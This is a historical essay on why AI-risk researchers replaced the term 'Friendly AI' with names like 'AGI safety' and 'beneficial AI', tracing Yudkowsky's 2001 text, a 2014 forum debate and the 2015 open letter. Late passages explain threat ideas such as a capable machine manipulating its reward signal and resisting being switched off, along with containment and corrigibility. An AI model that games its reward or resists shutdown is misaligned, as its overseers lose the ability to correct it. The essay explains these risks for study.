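# "Beneficial AI" and "Human-Compatible AI": The Names That Replaced "Friendly AI"

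## What "Friendly AI" meant by 2014

"Friendly AI" is the name that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI theorist, gave to an AI, typically one far more capable than people, whose goals lead it to benefit humans and not harm them. From 2001, a small group studying what very capable machines might do to humanity used the term. From 2014, researchers who wanted universities, funders and governments to listen to them mostly chose other names for overlapping work. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded that year, used "beneficial AI", and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, used "provably beneficial" and "human-compatible" AI. It is hard to judge whether they avoided "Friendly" on purpose, or what they promised in its place, without knowing what the older term meant to the people who used it.

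Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do most of the intellectual work humans can do. A superintelligence is a system far more capable than humans in nearly every intellectual field. Many people in Yudkowsky's circle expected AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence, because a machine as good as its makers at designing AI could redesign itself, and each improvement would make it better at the next one. AI safety is research on preventing present or future AI systems from causing harm. AI alignment, or value alignment, means making an AI system's goals match those of people. The term spread widely only after 2014.

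### Yudkowsky's definition

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (June 2001), a nearly book-length text, is the fullest early statement of the idea. It defined Friendly AI as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition sets a minimum level of capability but no maximum, so it covers both a machine that runs a city's traffic lights and a superintelligence.

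Yudkowsky wanted designers to design for superintelligence. He argued that a minivan can cross a bridge built for tanks, and likewise an AI that stays Friendly when it controls powerful technology will probably be safe in charge of traffic, but the reverse may not hold. He also thought the most likely outcome was a single machine that improves itself very fast and ends up with nearly absolute physical power. He therefore ruled out any safeguard that depends on the machine having limited intelligence or false beliefs, since the safeguard would fail once the machine outgrew those limitations.

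Yudkowsky used "Friendly" loosely, to mean outward behaviour that a person would roughly call friendly. He did not mean that engineers should copy the human instinct for friendship, and he admitted that twenty futurists would describe friendly behaviour in twenty different ways. His own working assumption, which he called volition-based Friendliness, was that the machine should not cause anyone involuntary pain, death or alteration, and should try to fulfil the requests of sentient beings. In what he called the Sysop Scenario, a superintelligence acts as something like an operating system for all the matter in human space, so that killing or harming a person without permission becomes physically impossible. He described this as an arguable consequence of his assumption and a side issue, but anyone who looked up the origin of the term would have come across it within the first dozen pages.

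Yudkowsky thought that listing good and bad behaviour was the easiest part of the problem. He distinguished between an AI making a given decision correctly, which he called content, being able to learn what people would count as Friendly, which he called acquisition, and wanting to learn it, which he called structure. He considered structure the problem unique to Friendly AI, because any capable system needs correct beliefs and the ability to acquire more, but nothing in ordinary engineering makes a machine care about what people would count as Friendly. If programmers got the structure right, the machine would help correct their mistakes about content.

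### Friendliness as the whole goal system

The structure Yudkowsky proposed distinguishes ends from means. A "supergoal" is something the machine pursues for its own sake, and a subgoal is something it pursues only because it predicts that achieving it will lead to a supergoal. In a Friendly AI, he wrote, Friendliness is the only supergoal, and every other goal gets its value from it.

The machine tries to improve itself, for example, only because it predicts that a more capable version will do more Friendly things. If that prediction turns out to be wrong in some case, the machine no longer has a reason to improve itself. It has no reason to follow any plan that doesn't serve Friendliness, so Friendliness never has to override a competing goal.

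This differs from the picture most people had from fiction, in which the machine has its own desires and its makers restrain it with unbreakable rules, like Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics. Yudkowsky called that the "adversarial attitude" and thought it would fail for a machine that can rewrite its own code, because a feature lasts only if the machine would restore it after someone deleted it. He answered the question of whether AIs would serve their own goals instead of humanity's by saying that goals do not appear from nowhere, and that Friendliness is what the AI wants to do.

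Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) made the same point more briefly in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, describing Friendly AI as AI with benevolent motivations that stay reliably stable as the system improves itself. They reasoned that engineers may be able to guarantee what a machine is trying to do even when they cannot guarantee the outcome. For example, nobody could have proved by inspecting Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, that it would beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, but an inspection might have shown that it searched for winning positions and not for losing ones.

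They then asked whether a machine that edits itself would keep its aims, and answered with a thought experiment. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that he knows would make him want to kill people. He refuses it because he does not want people killed. They reasoned that most goal systems should protect themselves in the same way, so nobody needs to add "an extra conscience module" to restrain the machine. The hard part is choosing, from the enormous range of possible minds, one that prefers to be Friendly. They noted that the argument holds only if the machine correctly foresees what its changes will do to it.

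The same paper suggests that, because human values are too complicated to write down by introspection, the solution might be an AI that learns them by watching people and asking them questions. Friendly AI, as its main proponents described it in 2010, therefore did not mean programming a moral code into a computer by hand. Russell later based his own proposal on a similar kind of learning from people.

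Yudkowsky did not stand by every detail of *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). After writing a newer introductory chapter, published in 2008, he asked people to redirect their links to it. In the chapter he used "Friendly AI" both for a body of technique and for its product, an AI created with specified motivations, and he explained that he capitalised "Friendly" to distinguish it from ordinary friendliness. Both texts held that the safety of an AI lies in its motivations.

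### A wide use and a narrow one

"Friendly AI" could mean either any AI that does people more good than harm or only a superintelligence that carries out humanity's values. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), an introductory article on the technology site KurzweilAI.net, used the wider sense, describing a Friendly AI as one that "takes actions that are, on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity". The opening of Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence* in January 2013 included both senses. Its first sentence described a hypothetical AGI with a positive effect on humanity, and the next explained that Yudkowsky had coined the term to discuss "superintelligent artificial agents that reliably implement human values".

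A modest medical program that saves lives is a Friendly AI in the wide sense but not in the narrow one. Yudkowsky's followers mostly took the narrow view. *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the wiki of LessWrong, the online forum where many of them wrote, defined a Friendly AI as a superintelligence that produces good outcomes, and left the safety of weaker systems to a separate field, machine ethics. According to the entry, a Friendly AI need not be pleasant company or even sentient.

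*Why We Need Friendly AI*, a short article by Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2013), appeared in the philosophy journal *Think*, online in December 2013 and in print the following spring. It shows why the narrow sense appealed to people. Muehlhauser and Bostrom argued that a superintelligent machine with almost any final goal, even solving a famous problem in mathematics, would want resources that humans depend on. The machine would also see that humans object and would treat them as a threat. Confining it might delay the danger, but humans would have to outwit something more intelligent than themselves, and a less careful team might soon build another. Intelligence would not make the machine moral either, because a mind can search cleverly for the means to any end. The remaining option was to put human, "or at least humane", values into the machine's utility function, the rule it uses to score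 possible outcomes and choose among them. Muehlhauser and Bostrom called an AI with such values a Friendly AI.

Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) saw a difficulty in giving a machine its builders' values. Had the ancient Greeks done so, slavery might have become permanent. One proposed remedy was to have the machine work out what people would value if they knew more and were wiser. This was close to an idea in Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which revised his account of what Friendliness should aim at. The new aim was roughly what humanity would wish if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, where those wishes agree. By 2014 some readers took "Friendly AI" to include this philosophical project, whose feasibility even sympathisers doubted.

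Some people who used the term complained about this slippage. In *Work harder on tabooing "Friendly AI"*, a forum post that predates the *Think* article, a member began by discussing Luke Muehlhauser's remark that Friendly AI "may be incoherent and impossible". The remark makes no sense if the term is used broadly, since nobody thinks the idea of a beneficial AI is incoherent. The member then collected published definitions. A paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom defined Friendly AI as "AI systems designed to be of low risk", while one by Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon defined it as an AI with "a stable, desirable utility function". The member thought neither paper kept to its own definition. The member worried that people would move from the broad meaning to the narrow one without noticing, and so assume without argument that a superintelligence with the right utility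 function is the way to get AI that benefits people.

Muehlhauser replied that his article with Bostrom was too short to clear this up. As an example of what he had meant, he said that perhaps only a superintelligence that extrapolates human values could benefit humanity, and perhaps no one will ever make sense of such extrapolation. Another commenter claimed more harshly that the term existed to win people's agreement before they knew what it meant, but offered no evidence for this guess about motive. The complaint about the definitions is much better founded, because the quotations conflict.

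Commenters on the post also found an even narrower use, in which "Friendly AI" meant Yudkowsky's own theory. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had praised the 2001 text, wrote in 2002 that Friendly AI was one approach to giving machines morality and that his own was different. In 2011 Mark Waser proposed "Rational Universal Benevolence" as a simpler and safer alternative to Friendly AI. These examples suggest that some readers took "Friendly AI" as the name of a school of thought.

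### Who used the term

The main user of the term was the organisation that published the 2001 text, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which kept using "Friendly AI" after renaming itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki, the institute turned from public outreach to mathematical research into Friendly AI in the same year. MIRI announced the *Think* article to its readers a day after it came out, in *New Paper* (2013). On LessWrong the term was common enough to have an abbreviation, FAI, and a list of open problems. Some of these were technical, such as how a system that reasons by formal proof could trust a rewritten version of itself.

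Fewer people used the term outside that community. The most prominent was Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. *Singularity Hypotheses*, an academic volume published by Springer, had a chapter called *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*. Muehlhauser and Bostrom named only MIRI and the Oxford institute as working most directly on the problem. The term did reach computer science students through *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a leading textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig. They credited Yudkowsky with the view that designers should build friendliness in from the start and expect their own designs to be flawed. Russell therefore already knew the term when he began to use others.

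In 2001 Yudkowsky invited comments from "the academic and futurist communities" and hoped to win over the people who ran AI projects. He had not coined "Friendly AI" with officials in mind. He opposed sending his text to Congress and doubted that a review board of distinguished elderly scientists would do any good. He did pay attention to how words sounded, and wrote in a footnote that he was phasing out "strictly Friendly" because of its connotations.

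He and his colleagues didn't need the term to describe their work, either. In the abstract of *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote of ensuring that AI "operates safely" as it approaches human intelligence. On the day it was renamed, MIRI (2013) restated its mission to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence "benefits society". MIRI was thus already using the vocabulary of benefit and safety before anyone proposed it as a replacement.

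The same announcement contains a little evidence about how researchers react to names. MIRI was changing its name to avoid confusion with Singularity University, a separate organisation, and researchers told it during market research that they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". They were talking about an employer's name, not "Friendly AI", so this is only a hint. Still, anyone writing to AI professors, a foundation or a government department in 2014 faced a similar choice. "Friendly AI" had a developed literature and a place in a standard textbook, but it was also associated with superintelligence and with Yudkowsky's theory of how to build it. A writer had to weigh the term's advantages against how readers might react to it, whether or not they had heard of Yudkowsky.

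## The 2014 dispute over what to call the work

In 2014 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, wrote *Some alternatives to “Friendly AI”*, a blog post about what the institute should call the subject of its research, and copied it to LessWrong. The post and the discussion under it are the most direct evidence of why people stopped saying “Friendly AI”. Yudkowsky and Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute, took part in the discussion.

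In May 2012, the forum member ChrisHallquist had objected in *Work harder on tabooing “Friendly AI”* that the term had several meanings. Muehlhauser was worried about how it sounded to people outside the community. He had recently used it himself in the title of his article with Bostrom.

### The names Muehlhauser considered

Muehlhauser granted that "Friendly AI" was the most established term and had some advantages. But he objected that people might think MIRI was trying to build C-3PO, the talkative robot from *Star Wars*, and that the name was "a bit whimsical for a serious research program".

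Muehlhauser thought newcomers would find "safe AGI" or "AGI safety" easier to interpret. He added that people like being safe, and governments like to say that they are paying to keep the public safe. A friend had warned him that AI researchers would take offence, because saying you work on safe AI seems to imply that everyone else works on unsafe AI. Muehlhauser had never heard anyone react to "AGI safety" that way. Researchers already talked about "software system safety" and "safe reinforcement learning" without annoying their colleagues.

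He was more worried that researchers would call the aim impossible. An AGI would be smarter than people and able to act in any environment and invent technology to achieve its goals, so a listener might immediately decide that nobody could make it safe. He answered that many things looked impossible until people had worked on them for a long time. He added that the world would not promise to give up AGI merely because making it safe is hard, so it was worth trying for a few decades. He doubted that this would reassure anyone much.

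"High-assurance AGI" came from computer science, where engineers design high-assurance systems from the start to give unusually strong guarantees of safety or security, because lives or billions of dollars depend on them. Autopilots and the software on Mars rovers are examples. Muehlhauser liked the analogy because MIRI was trying to work out what an AGI designed from the start for the strongest possible guarantees would look like. But the phrase sounded to him a bit like "Totally safe all-powerful demon lord," and he expected AI researchers to find it even less believable than "safe AGI", because the software that controls the European Train Control System has a limited job and nobody would believe that engineers could vouch for an AGI nearly as firmly.

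One commenter disputed Muehlhauser's description of the work and wrote that MIRI wanted adequate guarantees, which are much harder to get. He accepted the correction but couldn't see how adequate guarantees could be harder to get than the strongest possible ones. The commenter probably meant that the strongest possible guarantee may still be too weak.

"AGI control" and "superintelligence control" followed Bostrom's usage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Muehlhauser thought these names might be more believable because they would remind people of containment, and most people find it easier to imagine confining a powerful machine than building an unconfined one that is somehow safe. He thought containment was unlikely to be an ultimate solution but wrote that it was fine for people to learn this later, so he was willing to accept a misleading first impression if the name got people to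 listen. He worried that some people would hear "control" as an endorsement of slavery. He believed that conscious machines would matter morally and also supported methods of control, and it took him a while to explain how he could hold both views.

He gave three reasons against "ethical AGI". It sounded too philosophical, and many people regard philosophy as confused and unproductive. It might suggest that the research assumed moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, and many intelligent people reject that view. It also made choosing the machine's goals sound like most of the work, and he disagreed, as Yudkowsky had in 2001.

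Muehlhauser preferred "beneficial AGI" to "ethical AGI", but he thought that, like "Friendly AI", it did not sound like serious mathematics and engineering. Both names made him think of cranks writing at length, without equations, about how AGI must be nice and trustworthy. His objection was to "beneficial" as the name of one technical research programme. It has less force against the Future of Life Institute's use of the word soon afterwards, because the institute wanted a name broad enough to include law and jobs as well as mathematics.

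He concluded that "AGI safety" was his "least-disliked" term, but he wished he knew of a better one. His list did not include "AI alignment", which replaced "Friendly AI" from around 2015, according to the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers in the field.

### Ord's talks with the UK government

Ord agreed that the name had to be replaced. He called it "something of an albatross around our necks", because people who take themselves seriously can't take it seriously, which left researchers without a usable name for their work. He wrote that he could never use "Friendly AI" when discussing the risks of AGI with parts of the UK government, "at least without seriously undermining my own points". As far as he could recall, nobody had picked the term to win over policy makers or academics, so he was not surprised that other names now looked better for that purpose.

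Ord's comment is good evidence that at least one person who advised officials avoided the term on purpose, because he was describing his own conduct. It is weaker evidence about how officials would react to the term. He did not describe any who had heard it and stopped listening, and if he never used it with them, he could only predict their reaction. He did know the officials, though, unlike most of the forum's members.

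### Yudkowsky's case against "safe"

Yudkowsky spent most of his reply attacking "safe AI" and only a few lines defending "Friendly AI". Both of his objections to "safe" were about what the word would make people imagine.

The first concern was that people would suppose AIs are naturally dangerous for some mysterious reason, and that MIRI therefore wanted a special class of AIs patched to obey Asimov's First Law of Robotics and never hurt anyone. Yudkowsky believed that most possible self-improving machines would be dangerous because they would be indifferent to people. In his view, designers have to build an AI from the ground up with a utility function so close to an idealised human one that it rules out every "perverse instantiation", meaning every way of achieving the stated goal that its makers would find horrifying. Adding a conscience module to an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips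 would not make it safe.

His second objection was that "safe" is a "technophobic codeword". He asked readers to imagine someone campaigning for safe nuclear power plants to replace the existing ones. Opponents of nuclear power would not believe that any clever valve made a plant really safe. Supporters would know the safety was imperfect and feel unable to admit it. Supporters would also suspect campaigners from outside the industry of trying to make good modern plants sound unsafe, and of intending never to be satisfied. He could not imagine Bruce Schneier, a well-known computer security expert, backing anything called "safe computing", because everyone in that field knows nothing is perfectly safe.

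This mattered to Yudkowsky because most of MIRI's supporters were enthusiasts for technology. By his account, they had watched campaigners use "safety" to hold back nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and regulators use it to stifle drug development. To them the word meant spending infinite money on infinitesimal risks, so they would take "safe AI" as the start of another such campaign. He thought this explained why many people mistakenly believed, to his annoyance, that MIRI wanted extremely expensive precautions because there was some chance, however small, that AI is dangerous. He had rejected that reasoning at every opportunity.

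He wrote that the name "Friendly AI" was there "to just not sound like anything, more or less". He thought any more technical replacement should perhaps have the same quality, and he suggested using Greek or Latin roots. Failing that, he preferred "high-assurance AI", because it had no associations with campaigns against modified food and would make people imagine roughly the right kind of work, designing a system from scratch to support particular guarantees. Its drawback was that it did not convey his view that a low-assurance AI would almost certainly kill everyone.

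The name "Friendly" probably had connotations. The subtitle of Yudkowsky's 2001 text included the phrase "Benevolent Goal Architectures", and the abstract used "Friendly" as another word for "benevolent". One commenter on the 2014 post reported that, with or without the capital F, people thought a Friendly AI was one that is your friend or one that obeys orders. Muehlhauser told Yudkowsky that the name had come to sound like a companion robot.

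### Muehlhauser's answer

Muehlhauser replied that Yudkowsky's objections applied to "safe AGI" and mostly not to "AGI safety". Schneier might refuse to back "secure computing", but he was happy to work in a field called "computer security". The public understands that people in such a field try to provide reasonable security, not perfect security. Technophiles did not object to the name either, and many of them worked in the field. Like everyone else, they wanted their self-driving cars to be reasonably safe.

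He took the worry about patches more seriously but still thought it was small. He compared "AGI safety" to a rung on Wittgenstein's ladder, which readers climb and then throw away. Once people accepted AGI safety as a sensible subject, someone could explain that it meant designing the whole system for good behaviour. He pointed out that engineers already do this for other safety-critical autonomous systems, because almost any design will do something unintended in some state or environment. He admitted that most computer scientists knew nothing about this, so it would need explaining too.

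The two men disagreed most about whom the name should appeal to. Yudkowsky was thinking of the technophiles who supported MIRI. Muehlhauser thought that MIRI was short of brilliant researchers, and that attracting them would bring in money from technophiles and others. He called "Friendly AI" a "whimsical home-brewed term" and a "non-starter for many smart and/or influential people". He cited Ord's experience as evidence that the term also put off policy makers, but acknowledged that Yudkowsky cared less about reaching them than he did.

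Muehlhauser ran MIRI and tried to recruit people, so his opinion about researchers deserves some weight. But he named no one who had stayed away because of the term. He also said the name did the most harm when it came with other warning signs, which he listed as a "shockingly-arrogant-for-academia tone" and an apparent ignorance of related work. Researchers who saw those signs might have lost interest whatever MIRI called its subject.

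The thread did not settle the argument. A reply to Muehlhauser repeated that "high assurance AI" better captured everything he had described. Muehlhauser liked the idea of a name without associations and tried out "Certus-AI", from a Latin word he translated as "dependable". Someone pointed out that the name was uncomfortably close to "certifiable".

### Whether "safety" names the same problem

Some commenters cared more about what the new names left out than how they sounded. One wrote that a safe AGI need not be Friendly, and that a Friendly one need not be safe in the way a well-contained hostile one is. This commenter took "safe" to usually mean little change to the status quo, and expected governments and the rich to want an AGI that only automated existing labour. The commenter wanted an AGI that could surpass humans at achieving human goals, and thought "safety" and "control" left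 out this ambition.

Another commenter disliked "safe AGI" because it seemed to include machines that were Unfriendly but too stupid to be dangerous. Someone dismissed this objection because an average person would never think of it, especially as "AGI" suggests something very intelligent. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that people associate safety research with preventing harm while a system pursues its goal, not with giving it the right goal. People might therefore assume that AGI safety meant stopping a possibly unfriendly machine from becoming powerful enough to be dangerous, particularly if they did not expect a sufficiently intelligent AI to improve itself explosively.

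This objection is better than the one about technophobia because it doesn't depend on guessing what technophiles feel. Yudkowsky had always put the machine's goals first, so replacing "Friendly AI" with "AGI safety" made the name more respectable but less precise. Muehlhauser's ladder was supposed to make up for the lost precision, but it depended on someone staying to explain.

Another reader doubted that any message about danger would work well. The reader argued that most people think AI is very unlikely to become powerful enough to do serious harm, so they would consider the warning much less pressing than global warming. A name about benefits might avoid that comparison, though the reader did not propose one.

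### Other proposals and the poll

People around MIRI had been looking for another name since at least 2009. A commenter found an email thread from that year between Tim Freeman, Vincent Fagot, Anna Salamon and others on one of the institute's mailing lists. Four names from it had not yet come up in the 2014 discussion: "safely scalable AI", "humane AI", "benevolent AI" and "moral AI". The commenter copied the names without the arguments for them, so the comment does not show why people wanted to replace "Friendly AI". Muehlhauser's complaint about "ethical" and "beneficial" also applies to "humane", "benevolent" and "moral", since all three are words of moral praise. One reader liked "scalable" and suggested "stability" as another way to convey that the system's long-term behaviour was what mattered.

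Readers in 2014 suggested many other names, including "stable AI", "benign AGI", "humanist AGI" and "human compatible AGI". The last closely resembles the name that Russell's centre at Berkeley took two years later, but no evidence connects the two. A reader who favoured "secure AI" gave the fullest reasons, arguing that the phrase would link the work to provably secure computing, from which its techniques would probably descend, and that talk of security often persuades organisations to spend money. Others objected that people would think of protection against hackers, or of a secure facility, which keeps outsiders out and may well contain nuclear bombs.

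One reader suggested running a poll on the best-sounding name. Another complained that voters could pick only one option and said it would have been fairer to let them approve several. After looking at the results, a commenter wrote that there was a front runner, a term they already tended to use, and urged MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute to change the term they promoted. The winner was probably "AGI safety", which another reader called the best of the choices. It was not "Friendly AI", since the commenter wanted that term replaced. Muehlhauser told Yudkowsky that "even LWers", meaning members of LessWrong, saw better alternatives, though he would have expected them to be the most sympathetic to the old term.

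Muehlhauser also said that LessWrong's members were not his intended audience. One member replied that voters had probably taken outsiders into account and chosen the name they thought would be most effective. If so, the poll recorded insiders' guesses about how outsiders would react. Nobody in the discussion proposed asking AI professors or civil servants what they thought of the names, though MIRI had done something like this before changing its own name.

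People kept trading such impressions for years. *Branding*, a forum post favouring "AGI safety" over "AI alignment", claimed that engineers, politicians and military leaders perk up and start nodding when they hear "safety". Nate Soares, who succeeded Muehlhauser as head of MIRI, took a view closer to Yudkowsky's. In *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?* (2022), posted under the name So8res, he complained that people who talk about "safety" often endorse the precautionary principle, which he regarded as a refusal ever to take risks.

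MIRI changed its vocabulary gradually. While still drafting its technical agenda, it announced an online forum for researchers under the title *A forum for researchers to publicly discuss safety issues in advanced AI*. In the announcement, MIRI wrote of understanding "beneficial smarter-than-human AI" and, a few lines later, of solving technical problems in Friendly AI. A staff member told a LessWrong reader that MIRI was trying to avoid names like "friendly" and "normative". The staff member feared these names would make newcomers think that MIRI saw AI in human terms, did moral philosophy or hated technology. Yudkowsky had expected "safe" to suggest hatred of technology, and had defended "Friendly" as a way to avoid that impression.

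## The Puerto Rico meeting of 2015 and the "robust and beneficial" letter

In 2014 Muehlhauser had rated "beneficial" lower as a name for MIRI's research because it did not sound like serious mathematics or engineering. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute used the word alongside "robust" in the title of an open letter. Thousands of people signed it, including many of the best-known AI researchers.

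### The meeting in San Juan

The letter came out of "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", a private conference that the institute held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute's web page *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) includes the programme and a group photograph. The eleven-member scientific committee included Russell, his textbook co-author Norvig, the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, and Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the institute's president. The organisers kept journalists out and promised not to share anyone's talk without permission. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), 79 people took part, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the institute, paid for the conference on his own.

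The programme had long sessions on the economy, on law and ethics, on how and when people might create human-level AI, and on the "intelligence explosion", the idea that a machine able to improve itself would soon far surpass people. The older vocabulary appeared only in the intelligence explosion session, where one discussion question was whether "friendly AI" was possible. The organisers wrote the term with a small "f" and in quotation marks. Bostrom, Tallinn, the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, gave the session's talks, and Yudkowsky sat on its panel.

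The organisers therefore knew the term and were willing to use it among invited guests. They may have put it in quotation marks to distance themselves from it, or only because they regarded it as someone else's term. Muehlhauser, Ord and Yudkowsky, who had discussed replacing the name in 2014, all appear in the photograph, but it is not publicly known whether they raised the subject in San Juan.

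### The letter and its signatories

*AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) announced the letter for the institute on 11 January. The letter had already been "circulated at the conference", according to a participant's note on the Future of Humanity Institute's website (2015).

The letter is four paragraphs long. It argues that AI methods have become good enough to be worth a lot of money, which attracts more investment, so AI's effect on society will probably grow. The benefits could be huge, perhaps including an end to disease and poverty. The letter says that researchers have so far worked mostly on techniques that are neutral as to their use, and that the time has come to study how to get the benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". "Pitfalls" is its strongest word of warning. The words "risk", "danger", "superintelligence" and "Friendly" do not appear in the letter itself in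 the web version of the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Signatories recommended research to make increasingly capable systems robust and beneficial, which the letter explains in a single clause: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

On the day of the announcement, *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), reported over 70 signatories. CSER's founders all signed. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) reprinted the letter under the same title, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), in the Winter 2015 issue of its *AI Magazine*, and by then nearly 7,000 people had signed. The institute's annual report put the number at 8,600, and the counter on its website later reached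 11,251.

Russell is the first signatory, followed by Tom Dietterich, the president of the AAAI, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, a former president. Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the leading figures in deep learning, are all among the first thirteen. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky are 47th and 48th. The editor of *AI Magazine* wrote that the names were in order of signing, but someone may have arranged them, since professors and company researchers are grouped near the top and MIRI's staff are together further down. Either way, anyone reading down the list saw the leaders of the AI profession well before the people who had worked on Friendly AI.

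### What "robust" and "beneficial" meant

The letter referred readers to a longer research agenda, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), published in the same issue of the magazine. Daniel Dewey was a research fellow at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. The three wrote that they wanted AI that is "beneficial to society" and "robust in the sense that the benefits are ...". They then repeated the letter's clause about systems doing what we want.

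"Robust" and "beneficial" mean different things. A system can do what its owner wants and still harm everyone else, as a dictator's autonomous weapon might. Russell and colleagues knew this, since they asked whether such weapons would become the favourite tool of oppressors and terrorists. By "we" they apparently meant society as a whole, but they did not say how society decides what it wants.

Their short-term priorities begin with the economy. They wanted forecasts of which jobs machines will take over, when, and with what effect on wages, as well as studies of policies such as a basic income. They also wanted better measures than GDP per head of how people fare in a heavily automated economy. In law and ethics, they asked who should be liable for self-driving cars. If such cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual traffic deaths in the United States, the makers "might get not 20,000 thank-you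 notes, but 20,000 lawsuits". Other priorities were privacy, autonomous weapons and the professional duties of computer scientists. Hardly any of this had belonged to Friendly AI, even in the wide sense of the term, because most of it concerns human institutions rather than the design of a machine.

The computer science has four headings, and Russell and colleagues explained three of them with a question that an engineer might ask:

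- Verification means proving that a system has certain formal properties. ("Did I build the system right?")
- Validity means making sure that a system which meets its formal requirements does not also do things nobody wanted. ("Did I build the right system?")
- Security means preventing unauthorised people from manipulating the system.
- Control means keeping meaningful human control once the system is running. ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?")

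A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Engineers can prove such a theorem and still get a harmful machine, either because φ is false in the real world or because ψ was the wrong requirement, so verification does not guarantee validity. Russell and colleagues took an example of a wrong ψ from Russell and Norvig's textbook. If a robot vacuum cleaner is told to clean up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up. The requirement should have been a clean floor. Better proofs would not help here, because "beneficial" has no formal definition against which anyone could check ψ.

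Yudkowsky had worried about the same kind of mistake in 2014, using Bostrom's term "perverse instantiation", but in machines that might kill everyone. Russell and colleagues introduced it with the example of a household appliance, which a reader with no opinion about superintelligence could accept.

They also wrote that self-driving cars and automated trading had increased interest in "high-assurance systems". Yudkowsky's preferred name was based on this engineering phrase, which they did not have to defend here.

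### Friendly AI under other headings

The long-term section concerns systems that might learn as broadly as people do and outperform them at most mental tasks. Russell and colleagues argued that the probability of building such systems was not negligible, though they did not claim it would happen soon. They thought this probability justified a modest investment, just as people insure a house that probably won't burn down. They warned against confident denials by recalling that the physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

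The same four headings return in this section, and most of the problems that people had discussed as Friendly AI are under them.

Verification now includes systems that modify themselves, possibly many times. Gödel's incompleteness theorems make this difficult. A sufficiently powerful formal system cannot, in the obvious way, prove that a similar system is reliable without becoming inconsistent, so a machine that accepts only proofs would struggle to approve its own improved successor. LessWrong's members had listed this among the open problems in Friendly AI, and Russell and colleagues cited MIRI's work on it.

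Russell and colleagues discussed human values under validity. They thought it impractical to write those values down as a utility function, since nobody can yet do that even for a body of law. A literal version of the law would also work badly, because lawmakers assume that whoever applies a law already shares their background values. A very capable machine trained with rewards might manipulate the reward signal instead of doing what the reward was for. They therefore suggested research on machines that learn values, for example by inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring what someone wants from what they do. Yudkowsky and his co-authors had made a similar suggestion in 2010 and called the result Friendly AI, while Russell and colleagues wrote of "aligning the values of powerful AI systems with our own values and preferences".

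Under security they proposed "containers" for systems that might misbehave, as a fallback in case nobody solves the problems of validity and control. Under control they considered a machine that resists being switched off. A machine choosing the best way to finish a task has a reason to avoid anything that would stop it, including its operators. They called a machine without this tendency "corrigible", a term from a 2015 paper by Soares, Yudkowsky and two co-authors. According to the Gandhi argument, a machine will protect the goals it has. This is welcome if the goals are good, but it also keeps the designers from correcting a mistake in them.

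The agenda's arrangement also gave human control more weight than Yudkowsky had. He had relied on the machine's goals and distrusted restraints. The agenda puts the machine's goals under the same heading as ordinary specification errors and gives human control its own heading.

"Friendly" appears only once in the article, in the title of a short paper by Tegmark listed in the references. Russell and colleagues cited that paper for a point about how machines might learn human concepts. Yet they relied heavily on MIRI, where "Friendly AI" had been the working name. Eight of their references were written or co-written by MIRI researchers, and Yudkowsky co-wrote two of those. They did not cite *Creating Friendly AI* or anything else he wrote alone. They thanked Muehlhauser for feedback on their draft.

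This is good circumstantial evidence that the wording was deliberate. One of the three had just used "Friendly" in a title of his own, and one of their advisers had campaigned against the name. But Russell and colleagues did not discuss the term in the article, and they may simply have chosen "verification", "security" and "control" because their readers, AI researchers, already used those words.

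### A goal instead of a charge

Muehlhauser's friend had predicted that talk of safe AI would offend researchers, and Russell and colleagues met a reaction of this kind. They wrote that some people had called their agenda and the concerns behind it "anti-AI", a description they "vigorously contest". They did not identify the critics.

Their defence was that AI affects society more as it becomes more capable, and that AI researchers have a duty to make those effects good. They presented this as a "significant expansion of the field of AI itself". Researchers who accept this have more to work on and don't need to disown their earlier work. They also quoted the AI researchers Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, who wrote in 1994 that society would reject autonomous agents without "some credible means of making them safe". Both men signed the letter.

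Tegmark (2015) made the same point in *Let's Get Prepared!*, an essay for the website Edge, using fire as an example. People learned to make fire before they developed fire extinguishers and safety codes, and nobody would say that the inventor of the extinguisher was opposed to fire.

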